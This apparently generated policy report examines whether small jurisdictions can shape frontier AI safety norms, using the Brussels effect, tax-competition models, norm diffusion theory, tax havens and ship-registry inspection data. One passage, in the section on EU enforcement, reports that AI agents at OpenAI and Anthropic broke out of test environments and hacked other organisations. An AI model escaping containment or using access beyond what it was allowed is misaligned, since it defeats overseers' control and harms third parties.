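# Can small jurisdictions shape safety norms for frontier AI?

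## What counts as a small jurisdiction and as shaping a norm

A small jurisdiction is a state of fewer than ten million people, or a self-governing territory or federal unit of that size that makes its own law. Small jurisdictions have often legislated early on new technologies, such as online gambling and crypto-assets. Other states copied some of these laws. Some laws attracted firms that wanted to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, and some had no known effect. A small jurisdiction might now try to legislate first on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but this is difficult because almost nobody builds such models in small jurisdictions.

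Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025. The United States produced 50 of them, China 30 and South Korea five, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and "notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so the count probably overstates the smaller producers' role in frontier development. Hong Kong, with about seven and a half million people, is the only small jurisdiction of the seven. Small jurisdictions do not obviously lack skilled people, since Switzerland and Singapore, both with populations under ten million, lead the world in AI researchers and developers per head. But the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any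 other country.

### Where to draw the population line

Most states are small. Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded the Forum of Small States, an informal grouping at the United Nations, in 1992. It now has 108 members, more than half of the UN's 193, according to *Small States* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The forum's customary ceiling is ten million people. In the World Bank's narrower Small States Forum, 40 of the 50 members have 1.5 million people or fewer, according to the bank's *Small States Forum Members* (2023). A limit of 1.5 million would exclude Singapore and Ireland, which matter a good deal in technology regulation, so the ten-million limit is more useful here.

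There is no agreed population limit for microstates. E-International Relations' *Revisiting the United Nations and the Micro-State Problem* reports that Blair drew the line at 300,000 people in 1967, while Plischke in 1977 preferred two bands, the lower one for states under 100,000. David Vital, writing about small states in general, set a ceiling of 10 to 15 million people for advanced industrial states and 20 to 30 million for poorer ones. Wealth matters because a rich state of five million can pay for expertise that a poor state of fifteen million cannot. But wealth changes and population is easy to check, so this report defines a microstate as a sovereign state of fewer than about half a million people. That includes Iceland, Barbados and Liechtenstein, whose population of about 40,000 is far smaller than Google's workforce, and excludes Malta and Luxembourg.

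A small jurisdiction need not be sovereign, because a place can set rules for firms without having a seat at the UN. The Isle of Man, a British Crown dependency of about 84,000 people, has its own parliament and its own company and gambling law, although London handles its defence and most of its foreign relations. Delaware, a US state of about a million people, writes the company law that governs many of the largest American corporations. Excluding these two would remove some of the best evidence on how a small legislature can influence large firms. Existing research also includes such places. *Mainstreaming the study of small states and territories* (2018), which introduced a journal on the subject, covers "subnational jurisdictions" along with sovereign states.

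Unlike sovereign states, dependencies and federal units can be overruled by a higher government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge American states' AI laws in court. California, New York and Illinois, the states with the best-known frontier AI laws, each have well over ten million people, so this report uses them as comparisons rather than cases. Massachusetts, with about seven million, is small enough to count and has a frontier AI bill pending.

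### Frontier AI and the norms proposed for it

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so which models qualify changes as more advanced ones are released. According to the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also working on such models.

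A statute needs something more fixed, and most legislators have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act start at 10²⁵ FLOPs. California's law starts at 10²⁶ and applies its main duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen between the two. These are estimates because the leading developers no longer publish details of how they train their models. A small regulator that adopted a compute threshold would rely on numbers it could not check without the developer's help.

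A safety norm is a rule or shared expectation about how developers test, report on, release or restrain frontier AI, whether or not it is law. CSIS compared nine sets of such norms: six American state bills, the EU's code of practice, the commitments that leading companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities and a published safety framework, in which the developer explains what severe harms it is guarding against and how. Developers usually assess dangerous capabilities by evaluating the model before its release, which is called pre-deployment testing.

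There is less agreement on the other elements. Most of the nine include incident reporting, but their deadlines differ. New York allows 72 hours. California and Illinois allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the EU's code has four tiers ranging from two to 15 days. Independent evaluation means that an outside body, not the developer, examines the model. Legislators in California and New York each wrote it into a bill and later removed it, while Illinois made it compulsory. Thresholds are of two kinds, which are easily confused. Compute thresholds determine which models a rule covers, and risk thresholds determine when a model is too dangerous to release.

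Limits on development itself have the least support. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and none of the newer state bills in the comparison included such a requirement.

### Who sets binding rules now

The American position is hard to describe because its text and practice differ. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and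 similar work. The order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that major developers might decline to take part.

The companies have had little room to decline. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, which cut off foreign users for a few weeks. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argued that this showed how much of the world depends on Washington for access. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. This seems right as a description of how the companies now behave, though there is no licensing statute and a later president could drop the practice as quickly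 as this one adopted it. In October, Conner's follow-up to that analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), noted that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

The EU has the clearest legal powers but has barely used them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

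The Commission may soon use its powers under the Act for the first time. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations but had so far only asked questions. Some lawyers doubt that the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during testing. Small member states such as Malta and Luxembourg are subject to these rules, but the Commission, not their own regulators, enforces them against frontier developers.

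China has no national statute devoted to AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation", 2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, promised on 3 November to speed up work on one, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang gave no date. A small jurisdiction that legislated today would therefore do so when the largest powers have acted but have not settled much, and when part of the American rule is secret.

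### Four ways to shape a norm

A small jurisdiction can influence a norm because other states copy its law, and the copies may outlast the original. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the figure of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but CSIS finds that most of the state bills still use that figure as their reference point.

A small jurisdiction can also have influence through the firms that comply with its rules. A developer might follow a rule only within the jurisdiction, which changes very little if the country has half a million people, or it might follow the rule everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. When a large market leads firms to follow its rules everywhere, scholars call this the Brussels effect. A government that buys AI services can also secure compliance without a statute by writing safety terms into the purchase, if the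 vendor wants the business enough to accept them. *Small States, Big Signals* (July 2026), a study of eleven countries and territories by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), found that many of the most consequential decisions about AI happen in procurement offices and vendor contracts.

A small state can also shape a norm through diplomacy, when a treaty or declaration adopts an idea the state has promoted. Size matters less here because each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and because 55 members of the Forum of Small States formed a group in 2023 to negotiate such texts. The relevant texts on frontier AI include the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

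Finally, an authority can act on a firm that has its legal seat in the territory, meaning that the firm is incorporated or has its main establishment there. One regulator or court can then change what a global company does without persuading any other government. This power depends on where the company chose to settle, and the company may be able to move.

These routes differ in how much they affect safety. Compliance or an enforced order changes what a developer does with a model. A copied law or signed declaration has no effect until some developer behaves differently because of it, so counting copies or signatures can overstate a small state's influence.

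### Trendsetters, havens and laws without effect

A jurisdiction that passes a pioneering law can become a trendsetter, a regulatory haven, or irrelevant. A trendsetter is a jurisdiction whose rule others adopt, partly because it acted first. A regulatory haven attracts firms with looser rules than those of the places where the firms do business. A jurisdiction is irrelevant if its law changes neither other states' rules nor the conduct of the firms it addresses. Each category needs criteria clear enough to show when a case does not fit.

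| Outcome | What the evidence has to show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trendsetter | A later rule elsewhere shares specific features with the pioneer's, and there is some sign that its drafters knew the earlier law | The follower had its own draft first, or both drew on the same outside source |
| Regulatory haven | Firms moved in, most of their business is elsewhere, and the local rule allows something that those other places restrict | The firms came for tax, language or staff, or the local rule is just as strict |
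| Irrelevance | Several years on, no other jurisdiction has adopted the rule and no firm it addresses has changed its conduct | Negotiators took the idea into an agreement that did change conduct, or firms altered their plans without announcing it |

The categories can overlap. If a place attracts firms with a loose rule and its neighbours copy the rule to win the firms back, it is both a haven and a trendsetter, though its influence is bad for safety. Irrelevance is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because legislatures may take five years to copy a law, while a new generation of frontier models arrives within months. An AI law passed in 2025 that nobody has copied by 2026 may still spread.

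### Would the rule have spread anyway?

The phrase "in part because it went first" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and similarity between laws is poor evidence for it. The EU's code and the American state laws on frontier AI resemble each other closely, but CSIS thinks the pull of the European market is unlikely to be the reason. The texts developed side by side between 2023 and 2025, and many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, campaigned for S.B. 1047 and then chaired an EU working group on the code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another EU group and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing the bill. Largely the same companies lobbied on each text. If any one of these jurisdictions had done nothing, the others might well have ended up with much the same rules.

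Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than general resemblance. The earlier state bills defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths. California's final text lowered the number to 50, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts later used 50 as well. Nothing about AI makes 50 the natural figure, so it is implausible that each state chose it independently. Some doubt remains about copying because the sponsors of these bills coordinated with one another, which would also produce matching numbers.

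Compliance by firms needs the same scrutiny. CSIS observes that the strictest American bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. If a company published a safety framework the year before a law required one, its compliance does not show that the law had any effect. Provisions that firms were not already following are a better test of a law's influence.

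Choosing cases from memory causes a different error. People remember the small state whose law spread and the one whose licensed companies collapsed in scandal, but forget the law that nobody used. Suppose sixty small jurisdictions legislate early on a technology, other countries copy three of the laws, and two others end in scandal. Someone working from memory has five cases, three of them successes, and may conclude that going first usually succeeds, when the true rate is one in twenty. This error is especially likely with small places because writers tend to treat them as curiosities, a habit that *Mainstreaming the study of small states and territories* calls the field's "exceptionalism and exoticism". The remedy is to choose the technology first, list every small jurisdiction that legislated early on it, and only then find out what became of each law. Such a list is hard to complete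 for older technologies because historians seldom write about laws that no other country copied.

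## What theory predicts when a small jurisdiction regulates first

A complete list of early laws would show how often they spread, but explaining why some do, or guessing how a frontier AI law would fare, requires a theory. Scholars in three fields have developed relevant theories, and they disagree about small jurisdictions. Legal scholars have studied how large markets bring foreign firms under their rules, and their account implies that small jurisdictions don't matter. Economists have studied how small countries gain by undercutting large ones, so they expect small jurisdictions to have influence mostly by being lax. Political scientists have studied how states come to share a norm, and only they expect a small state to raise standards elsewhere.

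### Market size and the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argued that the EU was then the only jurisdiction able to set rules for the world on its own across several areas of law. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she listed five conditions, and a jurisdiction has to meet all of them:

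1. It has a consumer market so large that few global companies can afford to stay out.
2. It has institutions able to write and enforce rules.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. It regulates something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
5. Firms find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to run a different version for each market. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

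A small jurisdiction fails the market-size condition almost by definition, but it can meet the others. Bradford ties regulatory capacity to income per head rather than the size of the economy, which favours places like Singapore and Luxembourg, although people who can evaluate a frontier model are scarce everywhere. Some small states have the political will to regulate. Whether the law's target can move depends on what the law covers, since a company that trains models may leave but residents who use them will stay. Non-divisibility is a property of the product, so the jurisdiction's size doesn't affect it.

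How much the missing condition matters depends on the cost of compliance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state makes developers run tests and file reports that no other country requires, costing $5 million a year. Suppose also that 40% of people use the model and that each user yields $10 a year in margin.

| Market (invented figures) | People | Users | Yearly margin | Margin after compliance |
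|---|---|---|---|---|
| One microstate | 400,000 | 160,000 | $1.6 million | –$3.4 million |
| A larger small state | 6 million | 2.4 million | $24 million | $19 million |
| Twenty microstates with one rule | 8 million | 3.2 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The firm leaves the single microstate and complies in the other two cases. With these numbers, it breaks even in a market of 1.25 million people, well above the population of any microstate. The twenty microstates can get the firm to comply only if they accept the same tests and reports. If each wrote its own version, the firm would have to spend $100 million to earn $32 million in margin, and it would leave all of them.

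Only the cost beyond what the developer already spends for other reasons counts. If the microstate copies a rule that the EU already enforces, that extra cost is close to zero, and the developer stays but does nothing differently. The microstate's law can therefore change the developer's conduct only if it adds some cost, but less than $1.6 million. That range is narrow, but some requirements fit within it. For example, a developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities could probably send the results to one more regulator for far less than $1.6 million.

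The calculation changes if the rule affects the model itself and the developer sells one model everywhere. Bradford gives several reasons why a firm might do so. Separate versions may be technically difficult, as with privacy settings that engineers build into a product from the start, or they may cost too much. The law can also make separation impossible: two companies cannot merge in one country and stay apart in another. In all these cases compliance has effects worldwide, which is why the Brussels effect is powerful when it works, but the firm must also count the costs worldwide. If an extra month of testing delays the model's release everywhere and costs $50 million in lost margin, the state of six million is no longer worth keeping, and neither are the twenty microstates. Non-divisibility therefore makes firms more likely to abandon markets they can do without, even though it increases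 the influence of markets they cannot leave.

Leaving is easy if the firm can block access by country. An online service can usually infer a user's country from a network address or payment card, although people can get round such blocks. The microstate can then cost the firm at most $1.6 million. The firm can also release the model elsewhere on schedule and launch in the microstate later, in which case local people wait longer and nobody gets a safer model. Blocking works poorly for models that anyone can download, but this helps the state little because it may have no way to penalise a developer with no staff or assets there.

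Disclosure rules are a partial exception. If a developer publishes a test report to satisfy one country, people everywhere can read it. A disclosure rule that costs developers little could have effects worldwide, even where the developer could easily run a separate service for that country.

Reputation also complicates the market-size condition. Bradford observes that some companies accept strict rules to send a signal, for example by listing their shares on an exchange with demanding reporting requirements. Such an exchange does not need many local consumers, and a small jurisdiction with a respected AI certificate might not either. Tran (2026) develops a version of this idea in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, arguing that because even developers only partly understand their models, authority shifts to the institutions that audit and certify them. Tran also argues that the United States and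 China cannot credibly verify each other's claims, so technically capable third countries such as Singapore can gain influence by verifying them. This seems plausible as long as the certifier has access to the models, which developers and their home governments can refuse.

Bradford also describes how governments, as well as firms, adopt EU rules. Local companies that already comply may lobby for similar laws at home. EU rules are detailed and available in many languages, so a country with few specialists can copy them instead of drafting its own. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a think tank critical of EU technology rules, disputes that this copying is voluntary. According to the paper, governments, including Bermuda's, adopt European rules to keep market access and political favour, with little regard for local conditions.

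The disagreement over why governments copy laws matters for small jurisdictions. If governments copy mostly under pressure, few will copy a small state's law, because a small state cannot exert any. If they copy to save themselves the work of drafting, a well-written law from a small state could serve just as well, at least until a larger jurisdiction publishes its own.

### Undercutting larger neighbours

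Bradford expects the stricter regulator to prevail when her conditions hold, but economists who study tax competition have mostly expected a race to the bottom led by small countries. The standard model comes from *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993), and *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices* (Yaşar, 2025) restates and extends it. In the model, two countries differ only in population, and each sets a sales tax to raise as much revenue as it can. People shop across the border when the tax they save exceeds the cost of the trip, so a country that lowers its tax collects less from its own residents but attracts foreign shoppers. The small country has more to gain from cutting its tax because it has few residents and many potential foreign shoppers.

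Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small jurisdiction has a tax base of 1 unit and a rate of 20 per unit, so it collects 20. If it halves the rate to 10 and 2 units of tax base move in from abroad, it collects 30. A large jurisdiction with a base of 100 units collects 2,000 at the same starting rate. If it halves its rate and attracts the same 2 units, it collects 1,020, a loss of 49%.

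In the full model, each country also responds to the other's tax rate. If production costs are the same in both, then in Yaşar's formulas the small country's tax is (1 + 2*θ*)/(2 + *θ*) times the large country's, where *θ* is the small country's population divided by the large country's. Countries with equal populations set equal taxes. If the small country has a tenth of the large country's population, its tax is 57% as high, and the large country cuts its own tax to 70% of what it would charge if the populations were equal. As *θ* approaches zero, the small country's tax approaches half the large country's.

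Agrawal (2024) notes in *Limits to Competition* that the same logic applies to any tax base that can shift between jurisdictions at some cost, including company profits. Profits can move on paper while the business stays where it is. *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens* (Slemrod and Wilson, 2009) models this case, and in that model the smaller countries choose to become havens. Licence fees can bring a small government substantial revenue; according to *Market for Tax Havens*, financial services licences brought in 33% of the Cayman Islands' tax revenue in 2020.

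Havens of this kind also affect policy in countries that firms never leave. Wilson (2014) explains in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries* that when an ordinary country raises its tax on capital, firms there spend more on moving profits to havens. This added expense reduces investment by more than the tax alone would. Governments anticipate this and set lower taxes than they otherwise would. If safety rules worked the same way, a haven could weaken the rules of large countries even if it hosted no data centres.

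In Kanbur and Keen's model, a small country loses if it and a large one agree on a single tax rate anywhere between their existing ones, but both gain if they agree on a minimum rate in that range. The minimum makes the small country raise its tax, which eases the pressure on the large one and lets it raise its own. Agrawal finds that a common rate among only some jurisdictions generally produces more combined revenue for all of them than a universal minimum or a universal rate. A small haven might therefore oppose a uniform international standard but accept a minimum, and the other states could achieve a good deal without the haven's participation.

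*Sensitivity versus size* (Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan, 2025) shows that the prediction that small jurisdictions undercut larger ones holds with two jurisdictions but can fail with three or more. For example, Massachusetts has densely populated borders with both Connecticut and Rhode Island, while few people live along the border between those two. Massachusetts therefore has the most shoppers to gain by cutting its sales tax, and may set the lowest rate of the three although it is the largest. The paper also finds that only 16% of American counties with a higher tax than their neighbours were also the most populous. The same argument applies to companies, with the cost of moving in place of the distance to the border. The outcome then depends on how many firms are close to indifferent between staying and leaving. If few are, a small jurisdiction can regulate strictly without losing many.

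Yaşar adds that a small country with much lower production costs can charge a higher tax than its neighbour and still attract shoppers. Cheap electricity or a favourable corporate tax might do the same for a small jurisdiction with strict AI rules.

In two respects, lax safety rules are more tempting to a small jurisdiction than low taxes. Halving a tax obviously reduces government revenue, whereas not adopting a safety rule costs the government nothing at first. Most of the potential harm would also fall on other countries. If an AI accident hurt people evenly around the world, a state of 400,000 people would bear about one part in 20,000 of the damage but keep all of the licence fees.

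In models of tax competition, a company gets nothing in return for paying a higher tax, but an AI developer may well want a strict safety licence that its customers trust. Moving also achieves less than it does with taxes, because rules like the EU's AI Act apply to companies that serve EU customers, wherever those companies are based. A haven can free a developer only from rules that depend on where it is legally based or where it trains and tests its AI models.

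One defence of tax havens does not apply to jurisdictions with lax AI safety rules. The economist James Hines, whom Wilson quotes, argued that tax havens let other countries keep high taxes on businesses that cannot move, because mobile businesses can use the havens and do not need a general tax cut. But a dangerous model trained in a lax jurisdiction can also harm people in countries with strict rules.

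Evidence that AI firms would move for looser rules is limited. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn of a regulatory race to the bottom, but their example is autonomous weapons, where the competitors are states seeking a military advantage. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which 16% of AI start-ups said they were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad because of the EU's AI Act. Legislators were still negotiating the Act, and a company could say this without having to act on it. Start-ups can also move more easily than developers that depend on very large data centres.

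### How norms spread between states

Political scientists who study norms put persuasion at the centre, whereas explanations based on market pressure and undercutting leave little room for it. Their usual account, from 1998, describes a life cycle with three stages. A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs (states, organisations or individuals that campaign for it) convince a first group of governments. After a tipping point, the norm cascades as other governments join quickly, often without much demand at home, because they want to look legitimate, conform with their peers or be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

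Women's suffrage spread in this pattern. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it first, and Britain and the United States did so ten to twenty years later. By 1930, more than eighty years after the first American convention on women's rights, only about twenty countries had adopted it. About 48 more did in the next twenty years.

Norms have rarely reached a tipping point before about a third of the world's states adopted them. That is now 65 members of the United Nations. The Forum of Small States has far more members than that, so small states could in principle reach the threshold on their own. But under the theory, a norm also needs the support of critical states, meaning those whose absence would defeat its purpose. In the campaign against landmines, a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. France and Britain produced them, and their decision to support a ban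 in 1997 probably helped it spread.

Whether the United States and China are critical for AI depends on the norm. They produce most of the world's notable models, and the three leading developers are American. The United States is plainly critical for pre-deployment testing, because a testing norm that those three developers ignored would miss the most capable models. China is critical in a weaker sense. A norm that covered only American developers would still do some good, since fewer models would go untested, but those developers would be under pressure to drop it if Chinese competitors caught up. The United States refused to join the landmine ban, but the ban still spread, partly because every mine that another army gave up was a gain in itself.

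One country with enough computing power could defeat a limit on AI development by continuing development itself. The United States and China are therefore both critical to such a limit, and probably neither would accept it without the other. By contrast, a small state can adopt norms about which AI systems its government buys or allows in its hospitals, whatever the United States and China do. Its influence on frontier developers would then depend on how many other buyers adopted the same norms.

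Small states have some advantages as norm entrepreneurs. The political scientist Christine Ingebritsen argued in *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) that the five Nordic countries, each with about ten million people or fewer, had deliberately taken on this role in environmental politics, conflict resolution and aid, despite being militarily weak and economically dependent. In *Scandinavia in World Politics* (2006), she attributed their influence to legitimacy and to features of their domestic politics. An essay collection she edited adds that small states can make up for a lack of power with stronger commitment to a cause. A small foreign ministry can spend years on one priority because it doesn't have the dozens of others that a large country does.

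According to *Historical View on the Nordic Peace Brand*, the Nordic countries compete with one another to be known for peace, partly for status and recognition. A government that wants recognition may settle for a declaration that many states sign, even if it changes nothing.

A small state may also lack the credibility to influence others. In Dagens Perspektiv's *Norway leads on soft power diplomacy*, the researcher Wunderlich says that such influence depends on an image as a good international citizen and asks whether small states can be credible role models. There is some reason to doubt this for frontier AI, because a state with no developers gives up nothing when it calls for limits on them, and other governments will notice. It would be more convincing if it refused to buy a useful model that had not passed the tests it recommends.

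The life cycle is a weak forecasting tool. The scholars who proposed it admitted that they could not explain why norms tip or predict when one would. The figure of one third comes from a few norms that succeeded, and many others never reached that share. Some research suggests that norms spread more easily if they are clear and protect innocent people from bodily harm when a short causal chain links the act to the injury. Landmine injuries fit that description very well, but a catastrophe that some future AI model might help cause fits it badly, so campaigns on frontier AI probably face worse odds than the famous successes suggest.

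### Predictions that later evidence can test

If market size determines how a global firm responds to regulation, the firm will leave or ignore a small jurisdiction that imposes a costly rule of its own. It will comply if the rule is cheap to follow or the jurisdiction belongs to a larger market. This prediction would be in doubt if even one or two well-documented cases showed a firm making an expensive change worldwide to satisfy a microstate, without pressure from a larger market to do the same.

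The argument between Bradford and ITIF leads to predictions about how often governments will copy small states' laws, and which ones. If governments copy mainly under pressure, these laws should rarely spread, however good they are. If governments copy to save work, the laws that spread should be detailed and early, and most of the copying should happen before a large jurisdiction has its own text.

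The undercutting model predicts that havens are disproportionately small, get a noticeable share of their budgets from fees, and appear where a firm can relocate by filing papers without moving staff or equipment. With the correction by Agrawal and colleagues, it also predicts that some small jurisdictions stay strict and keep their firms because leaving is expensive. A strict small jurisdiction that attracted firms from laxer places, without low taxes or cheap power, would be a bigger problem for the model because it would suggest that firms value a strict licence, unlike a high tax.

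Theory predicts that small states' campaigns for norms will change conduct when the main producers join, or when the norm does some good without them. When the norm depends on the producers and they stay out, it predicts that the campaign will collect many signatures without changing what developers do.

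## What comparisons across many countries show

The undercutting model predicts that havens will be disproportionately small, which economists can test with tax data from most of the world. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) uses a list of 41 places that had low business taxes and were identified as havens in several authoritative guides. These havens averaged 1.1 million people, compared with 33 million for non-havens. In the earlier working paper (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006), only eight of the 39 havens with population figures had more than a million people. The prediction about size therefore holds, but many small places never become havens, and size can't explain which ones do.

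### Why well-governed small places become tax havens

Dharmapala and Hines found that governance explains part of the difference. Their index averages scores for political stability, government effectiveness, the rule of law, control of corruption, and accountability to citizens. The world average is zero, which is about where Brazil was in 2004, when Portugal was at about one. Tax havens averaged 0.73 and other countries –0.13. Wealth accounts for only some of this gap, because havens also tended to be better governed than other countries with similar incomes.

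They then estimated the probability that a country is a haven, using data on 208 countries and territories and holding constant income, population, region, UN membership, whether the country is landlocked, and its distance from the main centres of capital. A typical jurisdiction with under a million people had a 26% probability of being a haven if it was governed as well as Brazil, and 61% if it was governed as well as Portugal.

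The second figure is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 56 small jurisdictions. Dharmapala and Hines used a probit model, which combines a country's characteristics into a score and converts the score into a probability using the normal distribution. A score of –0.64 corresponds to 26%. One more point of governance adds 0.91, raising the score to 0.27 and the probability to about 61%. But the 0.91 has a standard error of 0.51, so if the starting point is fixed at 26%, the 95% confidence interval for the probability at Portugal's level runs from about 23% to 90%. The data from small jurisdictions alone therefore don't rule out that governance makes no difference. The estimate from all 208 places is more certain and is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

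The comparison also doesn't show whether good governance or haven status came first. All the havens were already havens by the early 1980s, but the governance scores begin in 1996, so revenue from being a haven might have paid for better government. In the working paper, Dharmapala and Hines tried to address this by using the origin of each country's legal system, which predates modern taxes and helps to predict governance today, and the result held. This method works only if legal origin affects haven status only through governance, which is doubtful for former British territories, whose law is familiar to investors in London and New York. The result also depends on how havens are defined. Researchers who replaced the yes-or-no list with an index of financial secrecy found no significant link with governance.

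Still, the link is plausible, because a company that builds or books something in a low-tax country needs to trust that the government won't seize it or raise the tax later, and a corrupt or unstable government can't credibly promise that. Dharmapala and Hines found some support for this explanation in the behaviour of American companies. In the better-governed half of the 55 countries they studied, each percentage point off the tax rate was associated with about 6% more American-owned assets, while in the worse-governed half lower taxes made no detectable difference.

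This matters for safety rules because the same qualities make a small jurisdiction a good regulator. Laffitte's *The Market for Tax Havens* counts Singapore, Ireland and Switzerland among today's havens. All three could plausibly hire people who understand frontier AI. A developer looking for looser rules would probably prefer such a place to a badly run one, so a small state's reputation for good government doesn't guarantee that it will regulate strictly.

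### Ship registries and port inspections

Dharmapala and Hines left Liberia out of their estimates because civil war had wrecked its government and including it distorted the results. Yet Liberia has the world's largest ship registry. In the working paper, countries that offer "flags of convenience" averaged 0.38 on the governance index, well below the tax havens' 0.73. This is probably because shipowners entrust much less to a flag state than investors entrust to a tax haven. The ship is usually outside the flag state, and the owner can move it to another register.

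A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, and that state is responsible for its safety certificates and the crew's working conditions. An open registry accepts ships whose owners have little or no connection with the country. On 1 January 2026, ships registered in Liberia had a carrying capacity of 447 million deadweight tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together these fleets made up about 45% of the world total of 2.5 billion. None of the three countries has more than six million people, and the Marshall Islands has about 40,000. The largest shipowning economies are Greece, China and Japan.

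The three registries clearly attract business from elsewhere. Showing that they are regulatory havens would also require evidence that they let owners run worse ships, and port inspections provide some. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those with serious defects. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions, a rate of 4.18%.

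| Flag | Inspections in 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% |
| Norway | 548 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Isle of Man | 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Cayman Islands | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| Palau | 146 | 21 | 14.4% |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% |

The three big open registries had a combined detention rate of 4.6%, against 4.0% for all other flags. The gap is small for registries that critics have long described as a way to escape safety rules. It may not reflect the registries' own standards, because rates depend heavily on the type of ship. Inspectors detained 6.8% of general cargo ships but only 2.0% of container ships, so a flag with many cargo ships will tend to look worse whatever its government does. Inspectors also select ships by risk, so these rates don't describe whole fleets. Ports in Asia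 and the United States might show a different pattern.

The differences among small flags are far larger. The Paris MoU ranks 69 flags by their inspection results over three years, and the Cayman Islands came first, with 299 inspections and no detentions. Six of the ten flags on its black list, including Palau and Comoros, belong to states of fewer than three million people. This fits the prediction that some small jurisdictions can stay strict and keep their firms. It doesn't show that shipowners seek out strictness for its own sake, because the Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man also offer low taxes.

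A flag can make the Paris MoU's white list with a worse-than-average detention rate. The MoU treats a rate of 7% as acceptable and puts a flag on the list if its rate is clearly below that. For *N* inspections, the flag's detentions must not exceed 0.07*N* – 0.5 – 1.645√(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*). Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections over the three years, a rate of 5.9%. That was worse than average, but its limit was 369 detentions, so it made the list.

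White-list status still has commercial value, because inspections are targeted by risk and a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the list. Ports can also ban a ship after repeated detentions. Over the three years they banned seven ships under Panama's flag, two under Liberia's and none under the Marshall Islands'. Elizabeth DeSombre argues in *Flagging Standards* that such pressure, along with action by labour unions, made low standards less profitable and pushed open registries to raise theirs. Traditional maritime states, meanwhile, lowered their standards somewhat by setting up second registries to compete, and she calls the result a race to the middle.

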